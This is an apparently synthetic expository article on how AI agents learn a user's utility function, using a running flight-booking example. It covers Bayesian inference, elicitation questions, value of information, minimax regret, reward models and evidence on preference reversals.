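# How an agent learns its user's utility function: asking, inferring from choices, and designer assumptions

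## The user's utility function and three ways to learn it

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that acts on its own to pursue a goal. Many agents act for a particular person, doing tasks such as booking travel, sorting mail, choosing products or driving a car. Such an agent needs a description of what its user wants. The standard one is a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the user prefers. The agent has to work out this function from what the user says and does, and from its designers' assumptions about users in general.

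### From rankings to utilities

Every utility function represents a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from better to worse and allows ties. A user has such an ordering only if they can compare any two outcomes and their preferences never form a cycle. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no utility function can represent their preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself.

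When a ranking of a few outcomes exists, any numbers in the right order can represent it. If a traveller likes flight C best, then B, then A, the scores 3, 2 and 1 describe those tastes as well as 1,000, 2 and 1. This is called ordinal utility, because only the order of the numbers matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

Ordinal utility is enough for an agent that can tell exactly what each action will lead to, but not for one that faces risk. Suppose the traveller can have a firm seat on B, or a standby ticket that leads to C with some probability and to A otherwise. The ranking alone can't settle this choice, because it depends on how good B is relative to A and C. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure this. Set the utility of A at 0 and C at 1, then find the chance of C at which the traveller is indifferent between the standby ticket and the firm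 seat. If that chance is 62.5%, B has a utility of 0.625.

Their theorem states that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and the preferences must not run in circles. There must always be a point of indifference like the one at 62.5%, and swapping one part of a gamble for something equally good must leave the whole gamble equally good. A person who meets these conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are now meaningful. An agent that is still learning about its user needs this stronger kind of utility even if every flight runs on time, because it has to average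 over the different things the user might want.

Nobody could assign a utility to each of several hundred flights. The usual solution, as Brafman and Domshlak explain in the tutorial *Preference Handling*, is to describe each outcome by its attributes (price, departure time, stops) and assume that its utility is the sum of one term per attribute. This assumption saves a lot of work, but an additive function can't represent some preferences. For example, a flight and a hotel room for the same night are worth far more together than the sum of what each is worth alone.

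Brafman and Domshlak also observe that when two options differ only in price, most people prefer the cheaper one, whatever the other attributes are. This matters a good deal for shopping agents, and few assumptions about a stranger's preferences are safer. It doesn't apply to options that also differ in other ways.

### Three flights

A traveller is choosing between three flights for the same journey. Flight A costs £90 and takes 11 hours, B costs £140 and takes 7 hours, and C costs £210 and takes 3 hours. Let the traveller's utility be minus the price, minus *w* times the hours, where *w* is what an hour is worth to the traveller in pounds. The agent then has only one thing to learn about the traveller, the value of *w*.

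| Flight | Price | Hours | Utility if w = 0 | Utility if w = 15 | Utility if w = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90 | 11 | −90 | −255 | −365 |
| B | £140 | 7 | −140 | −245 | −315 |
| C | £210 | 3 | −210 | −255 | −285 |

Choosing B over A costs £50 more and saves 4 hours, so it is worthwhile if the traveller values an hour at more than £12.50. Choosing C over B costs another £70 and saves another 4 hours, so it is worthwhile above £17.50 an hour. A is therefore best if the traveller's *w* is below 12.5, B if it is between 12.5 and 17.5, and C if it is above 17.5.

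A site that ranks flights by price alone puts A at the top for everybody, which amounts to assuming that *w* is zero. For anyone below the £12.50 line the assumption does no harm, since A really is their best flight. For a traveller with *w* = 25 it is expensive: A has a utility of −365 and C of −285, so taking the site's first choice loses £80 of utility. The name for such a loss, measured against the user's best option, is regret. (The traveller who was indifferent at 62.5% is this same person. B lies £50 above A on a scale that runs £80 from A to C.)

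### What people choose and what is good for them

So far *w* has been "what an hour is worth to the traveller", which is ambiguous because a utility function may describe either what a person chooses or what is good for them. A traveller might book the eleven-hour flight every time, even though they arrive exhausted and lose the next day. A function fitted to their bookings ranks A first, but one that measured how well their life goes might well rank it last.

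*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of user preferences. Stated preferences are those the user reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain the user's behaviour, and deep preferences are those that would best satisfy the user's deep values and commitments. An agent can collect reports and records of behaviour, but it has no direct access to deep preferences and must infer them from the other two. The flight example stipulates that *w* is the true worth of an hour, so answers and bookings are evidence about *w*, though they may mislead.

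In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences capture human values at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, so preferences are a poor substitute for what matters to someone. It may also be impossible to trade off some values on one scale, in which case any function that gives each outcome a single number misdescribes the person. They think a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on, rather than to satisfy its user's preferences.

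That is a serious objection to utility functions as a complete theory of what an agent owes its user, but a weaker one to using them to book a flight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow for learning a reward function in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, and most travellers do weigh money against hours. A utility function is harder to apply to a traveller who refuses to fly a certain route on principle.

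### Three sources

Declared preferences are what the user tells the agent, in answers, ratings, settings or instructions. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of AI agents, describes an experiment with people who do paid research tasks on the website Prolific. The workers wrote descriptions of the tasks they liked. One enjoyed games and puzzles, and never took a task that ran over half an hour, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A language model could rank the available tasks from that description alone.

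Inferred preferences are those the agent works out from the user's behaviour. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that detects that its client keeps returning to houses built after 2000, near parks, with large windows and three bedrooms, although the client has never named any of these features as priorities.

A designer assumption is a claim about what users want that is built into the agent before it meets the user. One example is the price comparison site's rule that the cheapest offer is the best, though how well that rule serves shoppers has to be judged from later evidence. An older, more harmless example is a game-playing program's assumption that its opponent will play to win.

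The three methods overlap somewhat. The language model on Prolific could also work out that a worker who dislikes audio recording would dislike video recording. The worker had not said so, and the model had not observed the worker turning down a video task. It relied on a general pattern about people that it learned in training, so the inference is closer to an assumption than to anything the worker declared.

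Most of the literature works with two categories. Viappiani, Pu and Faltings (2002), in *Acquiring User Preferences for Personal Agents*, divided preferences into those an agent acquires explicitly and those it infers from the context or adopts from other users. Their scheme has no separate category for the designer. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, had already included the designer, but in a different pair of categories: models of the user specified by either the system designer or the users themselves, and models the system infers from behaviour.

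Maes's *Intelligent Software*, a magazine article from the mid-1990s, does divide methods of building agents into three, though it doesn't discuss utility functions. Maes describes three ways to get an agent to forward any message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. The user can write the rule. Engineers can give the program general knowledge about offices, such as that assistants keep their bosses' schedules, and let it deduce the rule. Or the program can watch the user forward such messages and offer to take over. All three methods produce the same behaviour, but they can go wrong in different ways. A user can write a careless rule, an engineer can be wrong about this particular office, and a program can treat a passing habit as a lasting rule. Rich's grouping of designer and user together hides the difference between the first two kinds of mistake, which is a good reason to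 keep designer and user separate.

### Putting the evidence together

An agent may have some answers and some past choices from the same user, and they may disagree. Probability theory supplies a common frame for them. Write *u* for a possible utility function. Then

P(*u* given the answers and choices) ∝ P(*u*) × P(answers given *u*) × P(choices given *u*)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the prior, the probability the agent gives to *u* before it has evidence about this user. The other two terms are likelihoods: how probable these answers, and these choices, would be if *u* were the truth. The probability on the left is the posterior. Multiplying the likelihoods is legitimate if, once *u* is fixed, the answers tell nothing further about the choices.

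Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this frame to many kinds of human behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Their examples include comparing two plans, giving a spoken instruction, pushing a robot's arm and pressing its off switch. Each behaviour then has a likelihood under any candidate utility function, and the agent can combine the evidence by multiplying these likelihoods.

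The agent needs a choice model to turn a choice into a likelihood. A choice model is an assumed rule for how likely a person with a given utility function is to make each choice. A common one, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its utility). When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option.

This example applies the frame to invented numbers. The agent considers only three values of *w*, 5, 15 and 25, and starts with equal probabilities. The traveller remarks that price is what matters most. Under the agent's model of how people talk, a traveller makes that remark with probability 0.8 if *w* = 5, 0.5 if *w* = 15 and 0.2 if *w* = 25. But on an earlier trip, the traveller took C when offered these same three flights. The choice model has β = 0.05 per pound.

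| Worth of an hour | Prior | Probability of the remark | Probability of choosing C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.015 | 4% |
| £15 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.274 | 44% |
| £25 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.806 | 52% |

The posterior average of *w* is about £19.80. Utility in this example is linear in *w*, so the agent needs only this average to compare expected utilities. The average is above the £17.50 threshold, so the agent books C.

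The designer's assumptions can change the booking even when the traveller's words and behaviour stay the same. If the designer believes that most customers are bargain hunters and sets the prior at 60%, 30% and 10%, the average falls to about £16.40 and the agent books B. If the designer keeps equal priors but assumes people choose more haphazardly, with β = 0.01, the earlier choice of C counts for less, the average is about £13, and the agent again books B. If the designer lets the agent consider only *w* = 0, it books A, and nothing the traveller could say or do would change that.

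The agent needs the designer's assumptions to learn from the user's answers and choices. The designer supplies the prior, the set of utility functions the agent considers, and the likelihoods for both answers and choices. These assumptions affect how the agent interprets even a plain remark. Viappiani and colleagues note that people asked what matters in a purchase tend to say price, because they think of it first. A designer who accepted this would make the three probabilities for the remark nearly equal, so the remark would hardly change the result.

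The research systems have the same dependence. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had people show a robot arm the motion they wanted, which gave the robot rough probabilities for the weights. The robot then refined these by asking which of several motions people preferred. It learned only the weights, and the researchers assumed the list of features that the weights apply to. If a flight agent were built that way and legroom was not on its list, it could never learn that a traveller cares about legroom, however many questions the traveller answered.

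Learning the utility function from words works in much the same way. In the flight-booking task of *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the agent receives a request, books one of the available flights, and updates its probabilities over the weights the user might place on features such as carrier and price. The aim is for the agent to choose well from new sets of flights later without further instructions.

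*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task very close to the running example, with the user's choices as the only evidence. An assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user wanted, and tries again, for five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, stops and departure time. The user's hidden weight on each feature is one of five values, so there are at most 625 possible utility functions, and the user always picks the flight with the highest utility.

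Under those conditions the formula gives the best possible recommendations, so the researchers compared versions of the language model Gemma-2 9B against it. The version trained to copy the formula's recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time. The version trained on the user's true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model was close to the one in three expected from guessing. Training on the best guess from the evidence so far worked better than training on the right answers, which suggests that a learner benefits from being shown how uncertain it should be. But every designer assumption is true in this task, because the researchers built the user to match.

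The assumptions may be false for a real user. Jeon and colleagues suggest that an agent treat even an objective its designer wrote as evidence about what people want, and weigh it with the other evidence. An engineer who writes "minimise price" has presumably checked the rule on some examples. If those were all direct flights of similar length, the rule was a sensible choice for any value of *w*, so an agent that reasons this way will not conclude from it that travellers' time is worthless. They also warn that if the agent's model of human behaviour is wrong, learning from the user can leave it with a worse objective than the one the designer would have written by hand.

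## Asking the user: from answers to a utility function

Few people have a figure ready for what an hour is worth to them, so instead of asking the traveller for it directly, an agent can ask easier questions and infer it from the answers. This process is called elicitation. Each answer fits some utility functions better than others, and types of question differ in how hard they are to answer and how many utility functions the answers rule out.

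### What each kind of answer rules out

A standard gamble is a question based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The agent offers the traveller a firm seat on B, or a standby ticket that leads to C with probability 70% and to A otherwise. The standby ticket is better only if an hour is worth more than £21.25, so the traveller's choice shows whether *w* is above or below that value. To find the exact point of indifference, an interviewer repeats the question with different probabilities until the answer changes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give a medical version, in which a new drug either cures the patient's condition or causes a painless death. They note that people need training to answer such questions, that many still answer inconsistently after training, and that the result depends on the order in which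 the interviewer tries the probabilities.

In a trade-off question, the user compares outcomes that are certain. The answer to "Would you pay £50 to save four hours?" shows whether *w* is above or below £12.50. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) give a flat-hunting example in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*: all else being equal, is it better to have 30 square metres an hour from the centre or 20 square metres five minutes from it? The answer limits how much one attribute can matter relative to the other.

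In a pairwise comparison, the agent shows the user two complete options and asks which is better. A traveller who prefers C to A must have a *w* above 15 if only price and time matter. If the flights also differ in carrier and legroom, the answer rules out some combinations of weights but no single value of *w*. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) proposes using comparisons to tune hearing aids because people find comparing easier than rating on a numerical scale. Wearers can hear which of two settings is better but could hardly specify the setting they want. The agent assumes that each wearer has one ideal setting and likes others less the further they are from it. At each step, it asks the wearer to compare the best setting so far with another. The researchers tested this only in simulations.

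A single rating rules out very little. Four stars for B might be high praise from one traveller and mild approval from another. Two ratings from the same traveller are more useful. If B gets four stars and A gets two, the agent can infer that *w* is above 12.5, just as it could from a comparison. It can learn more from the size of the gap only if it assumes something about how people space their ratings.

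With a critique, the user takes the initiative. The agent shows flight A and the traveller objects that it takes too long. That rules out *w* = 0, but doesn't show how much they would pay for a shorter flight. Viappiani and colleagues turn each critique into a penalty that grows the more an option violates it, and add up the penalties. In their example, a student wants somewhere cheap, unfurnished and within ten minutes of the university. A program that responds only to the latest critique shows a furnished room at 400 Swiss francs. The student objects to the furniture and gets an unfurnished flat at 600 francs, 14 minutes away. They object to the distance and get a flat at 800 francs, then object to the price and get the 600-franc flat again, and the cycle repeats. A program that keeps all the critiques finds a 600-franc studio five minutes away, which suits the student best.

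Critiques can miss preferences because people react to what is on the screen. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only three-kilogram machines and never think to say that weight matters. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, chosen to appeal to users who had likely but unstated preferences. They measured accuracy by whether users kept their choice after reviewing every option. Suggestions raised accuracy by up to 78% for about the same effort.

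An open question, such as "What matters to you on this trip?", can reveal attributes that aren't on the agent's list, such as legroom. But the answer does little to narrow down how much the user values each attribute. A user could reasonably say "I'd like it cheap, but I don't want to arrive exhausted" whether saving an hour is worth £10 or £20 to them.

### Why agents add up attributes

Suppose flights have ten possible prices, eight departure times, five durations and three numbers of stops. That makes 1,200 combinations, but if utility is additive, the agent needs only 26 numbers, one for each possible value of each attribute. Additivity also lets the agent apply each answer to more flights, because a traveller who would pay £50 to save four hours on a morning flight would pay the same on an evening flight, with or without a stop.

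Some problems allow only part of this reduction. In the prenatal testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied, five attributes, such as the type of test and the health of the fetus, produce more than 70 realistic outcomes. Splitting the utility function into a sum of smaller functions, each covering a few of the attributes, would leave 27 numbers to specify.

Additivity assumes that the traveller cares how likely each price and each speed is, but not how they are paired. Suppose one coin toss gives either a cheap slow flight or an expensive fast one, and another gives either a cheap fast flight or an expensive slow one. Both offer an even chance of each price and each speed, so an additive function must rate them equally. Someone who would be furious to pay a lot for a slow flight prefers the first toss, so no additive function describes their preferences. The running example also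 assumes that the eleventh hour of a journey is no worse than the third.

An agent has to learn more utilities when the user's utility function isn't additive. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes an agent that bids for four goods on behalf of a user who may want two of them only as a pair. The agent has to learn a utility for each of the 16 possible bundles, whereas it would need only four numbers if the utility function were additive.

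### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent thinks that *w* is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 25. The average is 15, which gives A an expected utility of −255, B −245 and C −255, so without asking, the agent books B. If it knew *w*, it would book A when *w* is 5 (−145), B when *w* is 15 (−245) and C when *w* is 25 (−285), for an average of −225. Knowing *w* is therefore worth £20, and no set of questions can be worth more. If answering would cost the traveller more than £20 in time and annoyance, the agent should book B without asking.

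The single question "Would you pay £50 to save four hours?" achieves most of this.

| Answer | Probability | Average *w* after it | Best flight | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1/3 | 5 | A | −145 |
| Yes | 2/3 | 20 | C | −270 |

The weighted average is about −228.30, so the question is worth about £16.70. After a yes, the agent could ask whether the traveller would pay £70 for the same four hours. The answer would distinguish *w* = 15 from *w* = 25, but the question is worth only £5. If the traveller would pay £6 to avoid each question, the agent should ask only the first and book C after a yes, even though C is £10 worse than B for a traveller whose *w* is 15.

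In general, the value of information of a question is

Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best option after that answer) − (expected utility of the best option now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If the agent would book the same flight whatever the answer, the question is worth nothing, however interesting the answer may be. Mistakes also reduce the value. If the traveller gives the wrong answer one time in five, the £50 question is worth £6 instead of £16.70.

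Chajewska and colleagues built an elicitation method on this calculation. The program starts from a prior over utility functions, finds the best strategy under it, asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the prior and repeats. It stops when the expected regret of its recommendation falls below a set limit. Standard gamble questions normally cover one outcome until the user is indifferent, but this program can ask about a different outcome each time. They also proved that the most valuable threshold for a question always lies where two strategies tie, so the program has to check only a limited number of thresholds. In the flight example, if the prior is spread evenly over every *w* from 5 to 25, the best single question is whether the traveller would pay £60 to save four hours, which puts the threshold at £15 an hour, where A and C tie.

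They tested the method on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, recorded in an earlier study. The women had been deciding whether to have a test that detects Down's syndrome but raises the risk of miscarriage. Doctors had recommended the test to every woman over 35, although the best decision depends heavily on how the woman feels about each outcome. The program learned its prior from four-fifths of the women and advised the rest. It needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, in a model with 108 outcomes. The average regret was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. With a stricter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average regret fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some cases were much worse than average, and the largest regret was 0.28 under the looser limit and 0.087 under the stricter one. The recorded functions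 also supplied the answers, so the test didn't show how well the program handles confused or tired patients.

Boutilier adds the possibility of wrong answers and a penalty for each question, and points out a flaw in choosing questions one at a time. In his example, six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the agent doesn't know which two. The agent has seven options. Six are risky, each leading to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and the seventh is safe, with a utility of about 0.75. If the agent asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, the other loved outcome could still be on either side. The best risky option then has an expected utility of about 0.73, so the agent still prefers the safe one. No single question can change the decision, so an agent that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. But by asking a few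 questions in a row, it could identify the pair and raise the utility to about 0.95.

The remedy is to plan whole sequences of questions. Boutilier treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the planner can't see the true state, which here is the user's utility function. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute, and his approximate planner sometimes went in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Most later methods have returned to planning one question ahead.

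### Choosing questions without a prior

An agent may have no database of earlier users from which to form a prior. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* describes an agent that needs no prior. It keeps only the set of utility functions that fit every answer so far. For each option, it finds the largest regret that any function in the set would produce, and it recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

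Suppose the agent knows only that the traveller's *w* is between 5 and 25. Each flight's largest regret then occurs at one end of that range.

| Flight | Regret if *w* = 5 | Regret if *w* = 25 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £80 | £80 |
| B | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| C | £80 | £0 | £80 |

The agent books B, which can leave the traveller at most £30 worse off in utility. It can choose the question that most reduces the worst possible regret, assuming it gets the less helpful answer. Here that is again the £60 question. The agent books C after a yes and A after a no, and either way the worst possible regret is £10.

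This way of choosing questions is very cautious. If the traveller would not pay £40 to save four hours, A is certainly their best flight and the regret is zero. If they would, the worst-case regret stays at £30. Under this rule the £40 question has no value, because one of the answers doesn't help. Wang and Boutilier found that an agent can run out of questions that are sure to help while much regret remains. In their experiments, it worked better to weight the improvement after each answer by the probability of that answer. This method needs probabilities again, but only for choosing questions.

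Minimax regret doesn't need a prior, but the designer still has to set the range. Raising the top of the range from £25 to £40 makes the worst case for B £90, so the agent books C, though the traveller has said nothing. The method also ignores how common each kind of traveller is, so it would book B even if nine travellers in ten had a *w* of 5. Each answer permanently removes utility functions, so one careless yes can eliminate the true one, whereas a Bayesian agent that allows for mistakes can recover. Minimax regret is the better choice when a large loss would be serious and nobody can defend a prior, but a company with a million past bookings is rarely in that situation.

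### Language models as interviewers

All these methods need a list of attributes and a fixed form of question. Language models removed these restrictions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas had a model interview people in ordinary language and choose the questions itself. Handa and colleagues (2024) combined language models with the Bayesian approach and chose questions by expected information gain.

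Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's preferences, regardless of how the agent will use the answer. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. One way to calculate it is to take the agent's uncertainty about the answer and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's preferences.

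*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game of 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify, say, a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain (0.97 bits), but it would be much less uncertain if the player knew who the person was (0.17 bits), so asking gains the player 0.80 bits of information. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain even if the player knew who the person was (0.88 bits), so asking gains only 0.01 bits.

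In their method, the language model lists possible targets and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes several questions, and the program estimates the gain from each and asks the best. They tried it with six models and 300 targets. On average, it raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o, success at guessing animals rose from 45% to 93%. Without the step that discards conflicting targets, GPT-4o succeeded only 25% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may need less help.

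Choudhury and colleagues also tested their method on film tastes, which are harder to identify than animals. They wrote 200 profiles of film-goers and had a language model play each one. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Their method earned higher ratings than plain prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in the guessing game. The gain was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user ran on different kinds of model, which is closer to questioning a real stranger.

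A question can have high information gain without helping the agent decide what to do. Suppose half of all travellers prefer a window seat and half an aisle seat, and all three flights have plenty of both. Asking which seat the traveller prefers gains one bit, while asking whether they would pay £50 to save four hours gains 0.92 bits. An agent that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the seat, even though the answer doesn't affect which flight to book.

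*VISTA* (2026) partly fixes this in a system that learns people's values from a few survey questions. The system picks the questions that best predict a person's answers to a target set, and it stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of that from the best question at the start.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) returns to the full value-of-information calculation. Its agent uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and weigh each against the conversation so far. The agent then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, works out how well it could act after each answer, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

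The tests used simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone whose unstated preferences could include non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Given other users' preferences as examples, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The agent also did about six points better than a version that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, a variant that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality but asked more clarifying questions.

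In the same study, reasoning models given more time to think asked for clarification less often, and their answers did not consistently improve, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's general intelligence. The models seem to have spent the extra effort on composing an answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request. The results for both this method and *BED-LLM* come from simulated users, who don't get bored or give up halfway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list tests with real users as a next step. Their agent also has the weakness that Boutilier described, because it looks only one question ahead.

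Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the burden of answering questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives a simple model in which an AI tool asks about some features of the result and guesses the rest. The user's utility depends on how many questions they answered and how close the result is to what they wanted. Like the flight calculation, the model assumes that the tool already knows how preferences vary among users.

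### Comparisons and reward models

The largest use of declared preferences today is training language models. Human raters see two answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Turning comparisons into scores requires a rule, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If *r*(X) is the score of answer X, then

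P(X preferred to Y) = exp(*r*(X)) / (exp(*r*(X)) + exp(*r*(Y)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that to about 88% for the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair, it raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other. The adjustment is larger the less probable the network had made the rater's verdict. After many thousands of pairs, the network can score answers that no rater has seen.

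The formula also applies to flights. Suppose the agent goes back to equal probabilities for the three values of *w* and to β = 0.05 per pound, and the traveller says they prefer C to B. A traveller would say this with probability 0.08 if *w* = 5, 0.38 if *w* = 15 and 0.82 if *w* = 25, so the posterior probabilities are about 6%, 30% and 64%. With the choice model, the remark makes the two lower values less likely. Taken literally, it would have ruled them out, because C beats B only above £17.50 an hour.

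Ignatenko and colleagues use a slightly different formula, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which adds bell-shaped random noise to each utility before the user compares them. In both models, the probability that the user prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Ignatenko and colleagues also observe that the amount of noise can't be separated from the strength of the preferences, because a careful user with mild preferences and a careless user with strong ones can give the same pattern of answers.

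A rater's verdict is a declared preference, because the rater reports which answer is better and doesn't have to live with the answer they pick. Learning from verdicts still requires a choice model, because raters make mistakes and training has to assume what kind. Bradley-Terry assumes that raters make mistakes most often when two answers are nearly equal in value, and hardly ever when they are far apart. Raters also make mistakes for other reasons, such as tiredness, which the formula has no term for. If tired raters tend to pick the longer answer without reading it, the network learns to assign higher utility to longer answers, as if people valued length.

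## Why stated preferences can mislead an agent

The elicitation methods described so far treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the user's utility function. Asking more questions averages out random noise, but other errors remain. A traveller may have no settled value for an hour of their time, may leave out things that matter, or may name a sum they would never pay. Even an accurate answer can cost them money if the airline learns it.

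### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed students pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

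Someone with a utility function should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one, a pattern known as preference reversal. Few students chose the riskier bet and priced the safer one higher, so carelessness can't explain the result. Indifference can't explain it either, because the students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later contradicted them.

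Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people think differently when pricing a bet than when choosing between two. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to account for the risk, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing, and they focus more on the odds.

Real money didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 14 students received careful instructions and reminders of their earlier answers, then played the bets for cash. Eleven still reversed their preferences. The researchers interviewed these 11 and told the more stubborn ones how a dealer could exploit them. The dealer sells a student the riskier bet at the student's own high price, swaps it for the safer bet the student prefers, buys that back at the student's low price, and starts again. Six students changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three only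 after hearing about this scheme. The other two insisted that their answers were right.

The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals, as far as economics was concerned, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, they designed their experiments around 13 possible objections, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Reversals also occur without gambling. In a later experiment that Slovic describes, people choosing between payments such as $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years chose the earlier one 74% of the time, but put a higher cash value on the later one 75% of the time.

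Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, so the form of the question helps determine the answer. The flight agent may therefore get different values of *w* from the same traveller on the same day if it asks "What is the most you would pay to save four hours?" and "Would you rather have B or C?" If it treats both answers as evidence about a single *w*, it may settle on a value that matches neither answer and grow more confident in it with every question.

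The best reply is Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), which inferred what each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. These values mostly agreed with the person's choices between bets, and the few remaining reversals were small. When the same people stated values directly, the usual strong pattern of reversals returned. People are therefore fairly consistent within one type of question, so an agent that has to choose flights should ask the traveller to choose between flights. Consistent choices may still be bad for the traveller.

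Experience may also reduce preference reversals. Slovic cites two experiments that eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who flies every week gets some of that practice, far more than someone who flies once a year.

### Preferences the user has not formed

Most travellers can weigh travel time against price, but users may have no opinion on more technical matters because they don't know the subject. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a beginner buying hiking boots. Someone who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread) can't say what depth they want or use it to choose among the boots an agent recommends.

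Saracay and colleagues borrow a classification from economics that sorts features by what a person needs before they can form a preference.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | How the agent can help | Flight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Ask a question | Price |
| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | Cabin layout |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | Explain | Whether one ticket covers both legs |

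In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. Different people often chose different options for the same feature, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

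The study counted any written answer as a preference and didn't check whether people kept to it. The form of a question easily changes the answer, so other examples might have produced different preferences.

Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent recommends clothes, films or books. Each category has 100 simulated users, each representing a real customer. The user's target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. A language model plays the user, but it has access only to the preferences the user has formed so far. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, then searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. It succeeds only if the user picks the target.

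Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it was given the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any category. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question, and 27.7% with users who needed examples or explanations for some features.

The models asked plenty of questions, but none explained technical features unprompted. They showed examples, though their descriptions often repeated what the user had already mentioned. Replacing these with full descriptions from the catalogue raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%, so an agent could improve considerably just by describing its examples better.

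The simulated users are easier to deal with than real people in some ways. One relevant question, example or explanation is enough to give them a preference, and they never forget it or change their minds. But they can also need more help than real people. The researchers used purchase histories to decide which features each user would need help with, and concluded that all 100 book buyers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about the author. Many real readers could name a favourite author at once. The program that tracked the conversation also identified the features in an agent's questions with only 74% accuracy.

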